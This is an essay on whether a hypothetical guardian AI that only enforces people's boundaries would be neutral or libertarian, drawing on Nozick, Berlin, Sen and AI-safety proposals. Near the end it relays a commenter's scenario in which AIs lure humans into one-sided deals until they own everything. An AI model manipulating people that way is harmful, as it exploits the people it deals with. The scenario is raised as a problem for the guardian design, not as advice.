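# Is an AI That Only Enforces Boundaries Value-Neutral or Libertarian?

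## What a boundary-only mandate is and what neutrality could mean

A guardian AI is an AI powerful enough to enforce rules on all other agents, human or artificial. No such system exists, but since about 2022 a few researchers have asked what its instructions should be. Some think it should only stop people, states and machines from violating one another's boundaries, and otherwise leave them alone. Supporters see this as a way to use a powerful AI without first settling which values are right. Critics answer that the instruction itself reflects a set of values, roughly those of libertarianism, the political view that people own themselves and that others may do very little to them without their consent.

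A boundary, in this debate, is the limit of what an agent is entitled to control, such as its body, mind, property or territory. A boundary crossing is an act that enters or alters something within another agent's boundary without that agent's consent. A mugger who cuts someone therefore crosses a boundary, while a surgeon who cuts a consenting patient does not. A boundary-only mandate is an instruction to a guardian AI to prevent or remedy boundary crossings and to do nothing else.

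Under such a mandate the guardian would stop assault, theft, invasion and fraud (which counts because consent obtained by lying is not real consent). It would leave alone poverty, loneliness, bad choices and most disease. It would act only on boundary crossings, whatever the size of the harm, so it would stop the theft of an apple but would not help someone who goes hungry because nobody will hire them. Only some diseases involve a crossing. *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* (2023), which discusses a plan by the researcher David Dalrymple, suggests that an AI of this kind could keep people from dying of violence or pandemics but probably not of cancer, because a cancer grows inside the patient's own boundary.

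In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, Neyman (2025) imagines the United States and China agreeing to build an artificial superintelligence (ASI) that keeps the peace. An ASI is an AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. It would warn an invading state that the invasion would fail and, if the state went ahead, destroy its weapons without injuring anyone. National police would still handle one-off murders. The name comes from the night-watchman state, an idea the philosopher Robert Nozick made popular, in which the state only keeps the peace and protects rights. Neyman gives the ASI other jobs too, such as blocking early claims to outer space, so its mandate is not purely boundary-only. The pure mandate is a simplification, but a useful one because the dispute about neutrality is clearest there.

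### Why anyone would call it neutral

The best argument that a boundary-only mandate is neutral starts from what people who disagree about nearly everything could still accept. A hermit and a stockbroker have different ideas of a good life, but both need a body that other people do not injure and a home that other people do not break into. They can be given that protection without either changing their view. The usual liberal reason for wanting neutrality is that it leaves individuals free to choose between different conceptions of the good life (Lehning 1990). The political theorist Charles Larmore defines neutral principles as those "we can justify without appealing to the controversial views of the good life". Protecting people from one another seems to fit that definition as well as any principle does.

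Neyman makes the same kind of claim about states. He argues that there is some version of the proposal under which no powerful actor would want to prevent the watchman from existing, much as the American states accepted a constitution full of compromises because they all wanted a union. But he concedes that China's agreement might require an exception for an invasion of Taiwan, which weakens the inference from acceptance to neutrality. A party will sign lopsided terms if the alternative is war, so its acceptance shows only that it prefers the terms to fighting. Acceptance would support a claim of neutrality only if it came from people who were not bargaining under threat, including the people of Taiwan.

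### Negative and positive liberty

Isaiah Berlin's *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) separates two questions that people often run together. The first is how large an area a person has in which to act without interference from others, and the size of that area is the person's negative liberty. Inability alone does not reduce it. A blind man cannot read, but nobody has coerced him. The second question is who or what is in control, and it comes from the wish to be one's own master, which Berlin calls positive liberty. An editor's introduction to the lecture compares negative liberty to which doors are open and positive liberty to whether you can go through them. In this wider sense, positive liberty is the effective ability to direct one's own life, which may require resources, options or shared institutions.

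A boundary-only mandate protects negative liberty but does not promote positive liberty. Even what counts as a violation of negative liberty can be disputed, as Berlin shows with the case of a man too poor to buy bread. If his poverty is like lameness, he is unlucky, but nobody has made him unfree. If he is poor because other people set up arrangements that keep money from him but not from others, he can reasonably call himself a victim of coercion. Which description fits depends on a theory of what causes poverty. Designers who have a guardian leave poverty alone are therefore treating it as closer to lameness than to coercion.

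Berlin also says that someone has to draw the frontier between private life and public authority, and that where to draw it is a matter "of haggling". He argues that no activity is so private that it never gets in anyone's way, and that freedom for the strong can be deadly for the weak.

He also explains why people might want a powerful guardian to keep to negative liberty. Rulers who believe that each person has a "real" self that would choose better can bully the actual person and call it liberation. A guardian with no opinion about anyone's real self lacks this excuse. But Berlin adds that negative liberty concerns the area of control, not its source, so a liberal-minded despot could leave his subjects a great deal of it. A guardian AI that nobody can vote out fits this description rather well. The philosopher William D'Alessandro refers proponents of boundary-based proposals to the literature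 on non-domination, the idea that people are unfree under a master who could interfere at will, even if he never does. He also thinks these proposals have much in common with the libertarian tradition in ethics.

### Libertarians and other liberals

The history of liberalism suggests that a guardian could be both neutral and libertarian. *Political Liberalism*, a review of John Rawls's book of that name, observes that libertarian and egalitarian liberals both believe government should be neutral among conceptions of the good life. Their disagreement over the market and the welfare state is about what rights people have.

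A strong doctrine of ownership distinguishes libertarians. *Libertarianism, Left and Right* describes the school as committed to full or near-full self-ownership and best known, in matters of distribution, for rejecting redistributive taxation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, left-libertarians hold that people who take natural resources for themselves may owe everyone else payments in proportion to what they hold. A guardian enforcing left-libertarian boundaries would therefore collect and distribute a good deal of money while only protecting entitlements. The phrase "boundary-only" settles much less than it seems to until someone specifies the initial allocation, meaning who owns what before enforcement starts.

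### Neutral in aim, in justification or in effect

Philosophers have spent decades on what it would mean for a state to be neutral. Alan Patten (2012), in *Liberal Neutrality*, sorts their answers by where they look for neutrality in a sequence that runs from the state's intentions to the policy it adopts to the policy's effects.

- Neutrality of aim fails when the state adopts a policy in order to make some way of life more or less successful.
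- Neutrality of justification fails when the state's fundamental reason for the policy includes a judgment about how valuable some way of life is.
- Neutrality of effect fails when the policy in fact leaves some way of life more or less successful, measured against a suitable baseline, and the state does nothing to even things up for its rivals.

Tests of aim and justification are easy to pass. In Patten's example, a government makes the majority's religion official to strengthen its own authority. The legislators have no view on whether the religion is true, and both their aim and their justification are social stability, yet most people would say that the state has taken sides. Officials' aims are also not always visible, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* points out, so some theorists apply the test to the justifications that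 officials give in public. With a guardian AI, one might at least be able to inspect the written instructions, but the motives of the people who chose them would be as hard to know as any legislator's.

Neutrality of effect has the opposite problem, because almost nothing satisfies it. Patten, following Will Kymlicka and Richard Arneson, notes that basic liberties disadvantage dull and unpopular ways of life, which would keep more members if the law stopped people from leaving. A fair distribution of resources makes life harder for people with expensive tastes. Liberals do not think they owe either group compensation, so they cannot believe in a general duty to equalize effects. Some critics say that the liberal state is biased towards individualistic lives because it ignores the social side of the human good. Kymlicka (1989), in *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality*, replies that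 they misread liberal theory, though he grants that they raise important questions about state, society and culture.

Joseph Raz is more critical of neutrality in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). As Iwasa (2010) explains in *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality*, Raz borrows a story about two children who each ask their father to back them in a quarrel. The older, stronger child wins whether the father stays out of it or helps both equally. Staying out is neutral in a sense, but the younger child has good reason to find it unfair. Raz also argues that whether an act is neutral depends on the baseline, and that we have no rational grounds for preferring one baseline to another.

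### A monastery, a town and a river

Suppose a guardian takes charge of a valley with three communities. A monastery lives on a compulsory levy of ten sacks of grain a year from each of the hundred farming households around it. The monks need eight hundred sacks to feed themselves and maintain their building. A town of traders lies next to the farms, and a people who hold the river sacred live downstream. The guardian's one rule for all of them is that nobody may take or enter what belongs to another without consent.

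The traders benefit because they already live by contract, and the guardian now catches thieves and swindlers for free, so they can dismiss their guards. The monastery's levy is taken without consent, so the guardian ends it. If thirty devout households keep giving, the monks receive three hundred sacks and most of the monks have to leave. The traders also run barges through the river people's sacred water and rinse dyed cloth in it, without hurting anyone or stealing anything. The guardian does nothing if no one owns the river, but if the river people own it, the traders lose their route. The river people may also believe that nobody can own the river, in which case the only protection available requires them to claim ownership, which they regard as sacrilege.

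The rule is neutral in aim, since whoever wrote it had no wish to promote trade over prayer and may never have heard of the valley. But it isn't neutral in effect, because it makes one way of life easier and another almost impossible, and does nothing to offset the difference. A defender can choose a more favorable baseline, such as a past in which raiders burned all three settlements every few years. Compared with that, everyone gains from the guardian, but very unequally.

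Neutrality of justification is the hardest kind to establish. If the reason for the rule is peace, it is not obvious why the levy has to go, since the monks may have collected it for centuries without violence. If the reason is that a life is better when the person living it has chosen every tie, then the designers have ranked the traders' way of life above the monks'. Fairness is a better reason. The seventy unwilling households have their own ideas of a good life, and the levy uses their grain to support someone else's. Patten makes this argument about a town that taxes everyone to build a lacrosse ground, and I think it is the best defense of the guardian in the monastery case. But it has full force only if the background distribution is just. If the monastery owns the fields, the ten sacks are rent, and the guardian will collect them from the same reluctant farmers.

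An externality is a good or bad effect that an action has on people who are not party to it, like the dye that drifts downstream. A public good is something people can enjoy whether or not they helped pay for it, such as a wall that would keep floods out of all three settlements in the valley. A guardian with a boundary-only mandate will not tax anyone to build the wall.

Neutrality probably does not require that refusal. Patten prefers a standard he calls neutrality of treatment, which a state meets when its policies accommodate rival ways of life equally, whatever the results. If a town opens a field to any team sport, it treats softball and cricket alike, even if there are too few cricketers to make up a game. A guardian that only enforces general rules could plausibly pass this test. But so could a city fire department, because nearly everyone's way of life includes buildings that could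 burn, and Patten counts police, fire services and, less purely, schools and health care as compatible with equal treatment. The command to protect boundaries may well be neutral in his sense, but neutrality does not support the command to do nothing else. That command has to rest on a further view about what people may be made to pay for, and libertarians disagree with other liberals about this. Iwasa goes further and holds that minimizing the state's duties favours libertarian ideology over others. By his standard, every form of politics favours some conception of the good, so the guardian does too, but this does not distinguish it from its rivals.

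### Minimalist and maximalist alignment

Value alignment is the work of making an AI system act in accordance with human values. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) draws a related distinction between two kinds of alignment. Minimalist alignment ties an AI to some plausible scheme of human value and avoids unsafe outcomes. Maximalist alignment seeks the correct or best scheme of values for a whole society or the world. Gabriel thinks we may eventually have to go beyond minimalist alignment, because an AI could be safe and reliable but still far from what is best or what we truly desire.

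A boundary-only mandate is minimalist in content, since its designers need not know what makes a life go well. But its reach is as wide as any maximalist could want. The guardian enforces its few rules on everybody, so a mistake in them could be worse than a mistake in a long list that binds one chatbot. Minimalism as Gabriel defines it is also not the same as neutrality. He asks for a plausible scheme of value, and plausible schemes can still take sides. He does think the central task is to find fair principles that people would endorse on reflection despite their moral disagreements, and the guardian's defenders would say they have found such a principle.

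A short mandate may also be hard to build into an AI. Many AI systems learn by maximizing a reward, and rights are hard to treat this way because they forbid doing certain things to a person, however much others would gain. Gabriel reports that perhaps the most promising technical approach is to let a system optimize only within fixed constraints, but that programmers must specify those constraints completely in advance, and even then the system tends to respect them only approximately. For a guardian AI, programmers would have to specify where every boundary runs.

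## Deciding where a boundary runs: Nozick's minimal state and its critics

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) is the best-known defense of the night-watchman state, which only protects people and enforces contracts. Nozick calls it the minimal state and argues that nothing larger is legitimate. His opponents were anarchists, who thought that every state violates rights, and most other political philosophers, who thought that a state should do much more than keep the peace.

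Nozick begins with individuals who have no state and asks what they may do to one another, because he thinks people may not do through a government what they may not do to each other directly. A protective body therefore has only the rights its clients hand over to it. A guardian AI built by one company or one country would have trouble meeting this standard, since most people under it would never have handed over any rights.

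Nozick expects that people without a state would hire protection agencies, and that one agency would come to dominate each territory. A few people would refuse to join and would punish wrongdoers themselves, perhaps after reading tea leaves to decide who was guilty. The dominant agency may stop them because their methods put innocent people at risk, but it then owes them compensation, as the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains. In Nozick's account, it compensates them by protecting them too. Once the agency protects everyone in the territory and forbids private revenge, it has become a minimal state.

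Nozick also uses this account to explain why a state may charge one person to protect another but not to feed another. He argues that a payment is redistributive only if the reasons for it are, and that compensating someone for a wrong is a different kind of reason. The agency owes people free protection as compensation for taking away their right to protect themselves.

### Constraints and goals

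Nozick treats rights as side constraints, meaning limits on what anyone may do in pursuit of any goal. He contrasts this with a "utilitarianism of rights", which makes it a goal to minimize rights violations. The two views differ when one violation would prevent several. Suppose a mob, furious about a crime, is burning down part of a town and would calm down if the authorities punished a man they know to be innocent. Someone who wanted to minimize violations would punish him, but someone who accepted side constraints would refuse, even if the mob then killed several people.

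The designers of a guardian AI would have to choose between these views, because "prevent boundary crossings" fits both. A guardian that minimized crossings might frame or imprison innocent people whenever it predicted that doing so would reduce crossings overall. A guardian under side constraints would never do that, but it might let a massacre happen if the only way to stop it was to seize a stranger's truck. Nozick says he hopes largely to avoid the question of whether a constraint may be violated to prevent a catastrophe.

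He also leaves open what defenders may do to people who are dangerous through no fault of their own. If someone throws a man down a well, and the man is about to crush a person at the bottom, may that person destroy him with a ray gun? May soldiers fire on a tank if the attackers have strapped captives to the front? Nozick admits to tiptoeing around these cases. He says that any view centered on nonaggression must resolve them at some point, and a guardian would need the answers before it started work.

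### Crossing first and paying later

In his fourth chapter, Nozick pictures a person's rights as a line around an area in "moral space". Others may cross the line with that person's consent, but a legal system must decide how to treat people who cross it without consent. It could allow every crossing as long as the victim receives full compensation, which means enough to leave him no worse off than if the act had never happened. It could also punish every crossing the victim had not agreed to beforehand. Nozick rejects both policies.

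Allowing every boundary crossing as long as the crosser pays compensation would deter too little, because some people get away with it. Let *p* be the chance of capture, *G* the gain from the act, *C* the compensation, *D* the distress of arrest and trial, and *E* the cost of the investigation and trial. Nozick says that deterrence looks weak whenever *p* × (*C* + *D* + *E*) is smaller than (1 − *p*) × *G*. If a burglar steals $100 worth of goods, would owe $100 in compensation and faces $50 in other costs, then a 30 percent chance of capture gives him an expected cost of $45 and an expected gain of $70. He will keep stealing unless he also faces a penalty. If a guardian AI caught everyone, *p* would be 1 and the expected gain would be zero, so one of the ordinary reasons for punishing people would disappear.

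Full compensation also divides the benefits unfairly. If a haulier would pay up to $500 to drive across an orchard and the farmer would accept as little as $100, they could agree on any price in between. A haulier who may cross first and compensate later pays $100 and keeps the whole $400 benefit. A court could order him to pay the price they would have agreed on, but Nozick thinks the best way to discover that price is to let them negotiate.

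Nozick is more interested in fear as a reason to prohibit some boundary crossings rather than allow them with compensation. A man who hears that someone broke an arm and collected $2,000 may think that person got a good deal. But if a stranger tells him, "I may break your arm next month, and I'll pay you $2,000 if I do," he will spend the month afraid. Even if attackers had to compensate their victims for the fear as well as the injury, nobody would compensate the people who were frightened but never attacked. Nozick concludes that the public has an interest in prohibiting assault. The argument doesn't apply to every boundary crossing, since few people would be terrified to learn that someone might take their car and pay them for the inconvenience.

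Punishing every crossing would make life insecure in another way, because people cross boundaries by accident. Sometimes asking first is also impossible, for example when the owner is in a monastery under a vow of silence or when nobody knows in advance who the victim will be. Nozick leans towards allowing a crossing with compensation when it causes no general fear and getting consent would be very expensive, but he does not know how expensive it would have to be. He concedes that his considerations do not yet "triangulate a solution in all its detail".

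### How much risk is a crossing?

Most dangerous activities hurt nobody on a given day, so someone has to decide how large a risk of crossing a boundary counts as crossing it. A limit on expected harm, meaning the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, is hard to set because the natural-rights tradition Nozick works in holds that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. If the limit were a penny of expected harm, a one-in-a-million chance of doing $10,000 of damage would be a violation, and hardly anyone could drive to work. Nozick finds it difficult to imagine a principled place to draw the line.

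A society can ban a risky act, allow it if the person pays anyone he harms, or allow it if he pays everyone he puts at risk. Nozick considers payment to everyone the fairest but thinks the bookkeeping would be enormous. The legal scholar Charles Fried had suggested that people would agree to let one another impose normal risks of death, because each gains the same freedom. Nozick points out that a child who dies from such a risk never benefits from being free to impose risks on others.

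Some people have no insurance and could not pay for the harm they might do. Nozick's example is an epileptic who might drive all his life without hitting anyone. Other people may forbid him to drive, but because driving is a normal part of life in a society built around cars, they must compensate him for the disadvantage, for instance by paying for his taxis. They owe nothing to someone they stop from playing Russian roulette on them. Nozick sees that this principle depends on how one classifies actions, since playing Russian roulette is also a way of "having fun", which is a normal part of life. He leaves the principle unfinished and hopes that something like it will work.

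### Pollution

Nozick does weigh costs against benefits when he discusses pollution. He thinks a society should presumably permit polluting activities whose benefits exceed their costs, including the cost of the pollution. His test is whether the people who benefit would pay enough to compensate the people who suffer. An airport may run noisy flights if passengers gain more than nearby homeowners lose, but the airlines should pay to soundproof the houses and make up any remaining fall in their value.

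That last condition separates Nozick from ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which a project can pass even if the losers receive nothing. If every loser actually receives full compensation, nobody has been sacrificed for anyone else. But the homeowners never agreed to the noise or the price, and Nozick had insisted one chapter earlier that no "moral balancing act" can take place among separate people.

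Nozick treats small harms to many people as a problem of enforcement. If a factory costs every American twenty cents, nobody will bother to sue, although the total in 1974 would have been more than $40 million. He suggests letting lawyers sue on the public's behalf and keep the shares of the damages that nobody claims. He considers only pollution that lands on someone's property, including their lungs, and leaves aside things that nobody owns, such as a clean sky.

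Murray Rothbard, the libertarian economist who first got Nozick interested in anarchism, wanted no weighing at all. In *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution* (1982), he notes that few people want the law to punish wrongs such as ingratitude or being nasty to one's friends, and he argues that it should deal with pollution only when it is an overt act of aggression against a person or property. Rothbard would make the polluter strictly liable for such an act, so that he owes damages however careful he was. But the victim must prove actual harm and prove beyond reasonable doubt that this polluter caused it. The victim also loses if the polluter was there first and has acquired an easement, a right to go on polluting as before.

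Rothbard is stricter than Nozick with both polluters and victims. He gives a polluter no credit for the good his products do and gives a victim nothing for a harm that is only probable. But he must still decide which emissions are too small to matter. A critic writing for Econlib, an economics website, notes that people breathe carbon dioxide on one another all the time. If that is too trivial to be aggression, a factory owner can say the same of his smoke, and the critic sees "no clean way" to settle the matter by libertarian principle.

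### One factory and three rules

Take a factory that earns $5,000 a day and whose smoke does $2 of damage a day to each of its 1,000 neighbors. The damage comes to $2,000, so the owner and the neighbors together are $3,000 better off on every day that the factory runs. A guardian could protect the neighbors' boundaries under any of these rules:

| Rule | Does the factory run? | Owner's daily result | Each neighbor's daily result |
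|---|---|---|---|
| Consent: the owner needs every neighbor's permission | Not if one neighbor refuses | $0 after a refusal | $0 |
| Compensation: the owner pays for all damage | Yes | $3,000 | $0, after losing $2 and receiving $2 |
| Threshold: harms under $5 do not count | Yes | $5,000 | A loss of $2 |

The consent rule gives each neighbor a veto, which can be worth far more than clean air. If 999 neighbors accept $2 each, the last one can demand up to $3,002 before the owner would rather close, so everyone will want to sign last. The compensation rule avoids this but gives the owner the entire net benefit, whereas a deal that split it evenly between the owner and the neighbors would pay each neighbor another $1.50. It also assumes that somebody can measure a $2 harm for less than $2. Under the threshold rule, three such factories would cost each neighbor $6 a day, and none of the owners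 would pay anything.

Nozick would probably choose compensation, because the smoke frightens nobody and a thousand negotiations would be expensive. Rothbard would side with the neighbors if they could prove their case, unless the factory was there first. All these rules only enforce boundaries, but someone who cares most about clean air has reason to want the consent rule, while someone who cares most about cheap goods has reason to want the threshold. A guardian's designers have to pick one, and they can't work out which from the instruction to protect boundaries.

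### Who owned it first

The factory example assumes that the neighbors own their land. Nozick needs an account of how unowned things become someone's property, and he adapts one from the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke. Roughly, a person may take an unowned thing if this leaves others no worse off than if it had remained free for everyone to use, or if he compensates those it leaves worse off. Nozick calls this condition the Lockean proviso.

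Under the proviso, nobody may claim the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever he likes. The same limit applies to someone who owns one of several water holes if the others dry up by bad luck. The owner of an island may not order a shipwrecked sailor back into the sea. But a medical researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals may refuse to sell it, because taking the chemicals did not make them scarce for anyone else.

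The proviso puts few limits on owners. Nozick thinks private ownership has made societies so much more productive than they would be without it that a free market will not violate the proviso outside catastrophes and desert islands. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen thought this was the wrong comparison. Suppose two people each get 10 bushels of grain a year from a common field. One of them fences it, organizes the work better, pays the other 11 bushels and keeps 20. The proviso allows this, since nobody is worse off. But the other person might have fenced the field and kept the 20 bushels himself, or the two might have owned it jointly and bargained over the harvest. Nozick compares the result only with leaving the field unowned, so whoever fences it first can take most of the gain.

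### Property as interference

Robert Hale, a law professor at Columbia University, argued in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923) that a market economy depends on coercion by the state. A man without property has to eat, but all the food belongs to other people, and the police will stop him if he takes it. He therefore needs money, and without land or tools of his own he must work for somebody who has them. The employer never threatens him with violence, but the police enforce the employer's right to keep him from using the land or tools. Hale later wrote, in *Bargaining, Duress, and Economic Liberty*, that there was more coercion in freedom of contract "than is generally realized".

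This is not enough to condemn private property. Hale thought workers also coerce employers when they withhold their labor, and he did not regard all coercion as wrong. *Are Markets Coercive?*, an essay in a libertarian newsletter, reports that progressive legal scholars and post-liberal conservatives now both use his argument against capitalism. But public property also keeps people out, as when a city stops people from sleeping in its parks. Hale's argument shows that a guardian enforcing property rights is interfering with somebody, but it doesn't settle whether the guardian should.

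Cohen applied this point to liberty. If a man pitches a tent in a stranger's large garden, the police will interfere with his plans by removing him. Private property gives the owner freedom to use the garden and takes that freedom from everyone else. On this view, the man in Berlin's example who is too poor to buy bread lacks negative liberty in an ordinary sense, because other people will stop him if he tries to leave the shop with a loaf without paying.

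Libertarians usually reply that the camper has not lost any freedom, because he never had a right to the garden. They say a person is unfree only when someone stops him from doing what he has a right to do. Nozick reasons similarly about who should have a say in a decision. If four men propose to a woman, her choice will greatly affect all of them, but it would be absurd to let them vote on it, because she has the right to decide.

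Cohen answered that libertarians who define freedom by rights cannot defend property rights by appealing to freedom, because the argument would be circular. They would be saying that the state should enforce property rights to protect freedom, while counting something as a loss of freedom only if it violates rights such as property. The definition also has the strange result that a justly convicted murderer in a locked cell has lost no freedom.

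Cohen's criticism has a parallel in Nozick's own discussion of neutrality. Nozick responds to the objection that the minimal state is biased against people who would be richer if they could seize what others own. He replies that a ban on rape may benefit women more than men without being biased, because there is an independent reason for the ban. He concludes that calling a rule nonneutral presupposes that it is unfair. This is a good answer to people who want to seize others' property. But if we can only tell that a rule is neutral once we know that it is justified, then its neutrality cannot be part of the justification. Anyone who accepts Nozick's account of neutrality must therefore justify a boundary-only mandate on other grounds before calling it neutral.

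### Has Nozick justified the rights?

In "Libertarianism without Foundations" (1975), his review of Nozick's book, Thomas Nagel accepts that people have very strong rights against being killed, injured or imprisoned, but he sees no reason to think that property rights are equally strong. If some rights are weaker than others, it could be permissible for a state to tax people to relieve misery but not to kill one person for the benefit of others.

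The Fraser Institute's *Theory of Rights* (2022) objects to "incautious critics" who say that Nozick simply assumes rights, and it points to an argument in his third chapter. People who go to the dentist accept pain now to avoid worse pain later, and they themselves benefit. Sacrificing one person for others can't be justified this way, because there is no social being that both suffers the loss and enjoys the gain, only separate people, one of whom has lost. Nozick thinks that this separateness best explains why side constraints exist, and that it also supports a ban on aggression.

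So Nozick has an argument, but it doesn't answer Nagel. The fact that people lead separate lives may explain why it is wrong to kill one man to save five. It is much harder to see why that fact forbids a 1 percent tax to feed the hungry, and Nozick needs it to forbid both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* still lists the underpinning of his rights, "if any", first among the topics that need discussion. It also reports that Nozick still placed himself within the general framework of libertarianism in 2001. At that time he held that a society should enforce only an "ethics of respect", made up of negative rights, which is very close to a boundary-only mandate.

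### Self-ownership with a different allocation

Left-libertarians keep self-ownership but put stricter conditions than Nozick does on taking natural resources. Hillel Steiner would give everyone an equal share of their value, so a landowner would pay the value of the bare land into a common fund. Michael Otsuka would let people take resources only if they left enough for everyone else to have an equally good share. He measures a share by the opportunity for well-being it gives its owner, so a disabled person might be entitled to more resources than an athlete.

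If the air belongs to everyone equally, the factory owner must pay rent for using it, even to people who live upwind and suffer no damage. If the rent is $1,000 a day and the region has 10,000 people, each person gets ten cents, and the owner has $2,000 left after paying the rent and compensating his neighbors.

A guardian that collected this rent would still not be neutral. People who think that land belongs to their ancestors, to God or to nobody have no more reason to accept equal shares than to accept first come, first served.

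### Apocalypse insurance

The AI researcher Nate Soares applied a strict libertarian view of risk to AI developers in *Apocalypse insurance, and the hardline libertarian take on AI risk* (2023). He begins with a neighbor whose factory fills the air with lead dust, and many libertarians would make the neighbor pay for the damage. But some people can do more damage than they could ever pay for, which insurance can help cover. If each of a hundred people has a 1 percent chance of causing damage ten times greater than he can afford, they can cover the expected loss by each paying in about a tenth of what he has. Soares thinks that someone who takes a large risk without such insurance keeps the gains and leaves the losses to others, which he calls "theft with extra steps".

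Ordinary insurance doesn't work for a disaster that would kill everyone, because the insurer would never have to pay a claim and could sell the policy cheaply however great the risk. Soares therefore wants developers to pay everyone they endanger in advance, an arrangement that Nozick considered the fairest and least practical. Soares believes that AI developers are putting everyone at very great risk, so he concludes that they should stop until they can pay, which he considers consistent with libertarian principles. Rothbard's rule would let developers continue, because people could sue only after actual harm, and nobody would survive an extinction to do so.

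In the discussion under *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI*, one commenter estimated that developers would owe about $100 billion a year, assuming a 0.38 percent chance of an AI apocalypse before 2100 and a world worth twenty times its annual output. The commenter called this a vast underestimate because it puts no value on human life. By the same arithmetic, anyone with more than a one-in-25-million chance of destroying the world would owe $1 million a year. A developer might also offer to pay with a slightly larger share of the universe it hoped to control, and then carry on as before. Soares replied that imposing risks one cannot pay for is "an indirect form of probabilistic theft", and that he was not proposing a finished policy.

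Other commenters raised problems like those in the factory example. One said that he would accept a 16 percent chance of death for $1 million, but that if he already had $50 million he would refuse any sum. A single rich person could then stop every developer, just as a single neighbor could close the factory under the consent rule. Another objected that libertarians want the law to forbid a small, clear set of harms, and that punishing expected harm would give lawmakers wide discretion. This objection is also serious for a guardian AI, since it would have to estimate the risks itself and nobody could easily overrule it. Soares doubts that the world could run such a scheme and advocates a global shutdown of AI development enforced by states.

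More recent proposals deal with smaller disasters. Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines when insurance reduces harm. One complication it discusses is that some firms are "judgment-proof", meaning they could not pay the damages they might owe. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) recommends catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster occurs. Such bonds could cover losses too large for an ordinary insurer, but they can pay only survivors.

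None of this helps people whom AI harms without crossing a boundary. A commenter on Soares's post imagined AIs that gradually become better than humans at every job and outbid them for all resources, until humans have nothing. Another commenter thought this would be acceptable if every living person first received a share of the universe, though he admitted that random shares would be arbitrary. The first replied that AIs would offer people attractive short-term deals until they owned everything. A guardian that only enforces boundaries would have to enforce those sales as long as the sellers consented without being deceived.

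## Shared ways of life and collective projects

Some people mainly want to run their own lives, while others care how their whole society lives, for example whether people share a day of rest or still speak their grandparents' language. A guardian that only enforces boundaries can give a man who wants to be left alone nearly everything he asks for, but it can offer a woman who wants to live in a devout country only the chance to be devout herself. Critics conclude that this mandate suits the first group and fails the second.

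### Two readers and one book

The economist Amartya Sen proved a theorem that bears on this objection. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), he starts from the common complaint that majority rule lets most people decide matters that are one person's own business, such as the color of his walls. He then asks whether a society can protect a little private choice and also satisfy the Pareto principle, which says that if everybody prefers one outcome to another, society should prefer it too.

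His example has one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two men, now usually called Prude and Lewd. Either Prude reads the book, Lewd reads it, or nobody does.

- Prude would most like nobody to read it. Failing that, he would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it.
- Lewd would most like Prude to read it. Failing that, he would rather read it himself than let it go unread.

*Lewd and Prude* (Crooked Timber, 2009) explains that Lewd ranks the outcomes as he does because he wants to corrupt Prude even more than he wants to enjoy the book. Prude thinks the book will do less damage if he reads it than if Lewd does. Sen's argument then takes three steps.

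1. If the choice is between Prude reading the book and nobody reading it, a liberal society lets Prude decide. He would rather not, so society ranks "nobody" above "Prude".
2. If the choice is between Lewd reading it and nobody reading it, Lewd decides. Society ranks "Lewd" above "nobody".
3. Both men would rather Prude read it than Lewd. By the Pareto principle, society ranks "Prude" above "Lewd".

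So "nobody" beats "Prude", "Prude" beats "Lewd", and "Lewd" beats "nobody". Econlib describes this as a cycle in which society prefers another outcome to whichever one it picks. Sen showed more generally that no method of social choice can at once handle every possible set of preferences, obey the Pareto principle, and give at least two people the final say over one pair of outcomes each.

A guardian that enforced boundaries would end up with Lewd reading the book, because nobody could make Prude read it or take it away from Lewd. Yet both men would prefer Prude to have it. The problem arises because each cares what the other reads. If each cared only about his own reading, Lewd would take the book, Prude would not mind, and there would be no cycle.

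The theorem is a problem for non-libertarians too, since a generous welfare state that lets people choose their own books faces the same cycle. Defining freedom as non-domination instead of non-interference does not help much. In *The impossibility of a Paretian republican*, List (2004) finds that freedom as non-domination has nearly the same formal structure as Sen's and leads to a version of the same paradox.

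### Taking outcomes off the menu

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick argues that Sen is wrong to treat a right as the power to fix part of society's ranking. He thinks a right removes outcomes before anyone ranks them. Prude uses his right to rule out "Prude reads", and Lewd uses his to rule out "nobody reads". Only one outcome is left, so society has nothing to rank.

This removes the contradiction, but there is still another outcome that both men would prefer. Nozick can accept that, because he doesn't think rights exist to satisfy preferences. It is harder to accept for someone who supports a guardian on the ground that everyone would agree to it, since here everyone agrees on a different outcome.

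Another reply is that Prude and Lewd can sign a contract. In the Crooked Timber passage, they agree that Prude alone will read the book. Both consent and are better off, and a guardian that enforces contracts can enforce this one. But once Prude has the book, he would rather leave it on a shelf, because his favorite outcome is that nobody reads it. Someone would have to watch him read to make sure he didn't skip pages. Sen himself raised this problem in later work. A guardian AI could probably do the monitoring easily, but few people would call the result liberal.

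Contracts also become harder to agree on as the group grows. In a village that wants quiet Sundays, one chainsaw owner can refuse to sign unless the others pay a large sum. Even if every resident signs, the next generation will not have agreed to the contract.

A follower of John Stuart Mill might answer Sen by applying the Pareto principle to the choice of a general code of rights rather than to each book. Prude and Lewd could both prefer a code that lets everyone choose what to read, since the next book might be one that Prude loves and Lewd wants to burn. But this works only if both do prefer that code, and someone who thinks a decent society has public standards about what people read has no reason to vote for it.

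### Where choosers come from

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor aimed his essay *Atomism* (1979) partly at Nozick. Taylor uses "atomism" for the view that individuals have rights first and owe something to society only if they agree to it or benefit from it. He argues that we think people have rights because they have capacities that command respect, such as the capacity to form their own idea of how to live. If this capacity is worth protecting, it is also worth developing, and nobody develops it alone. People learn it from their families, and from schools, books, courts and political arguments that took centuries to build up. Taylor concludes that anyone who claims the right to choose has an obligation to help sustain the kind of society that produces people who can choose, whether or not she agreed to.

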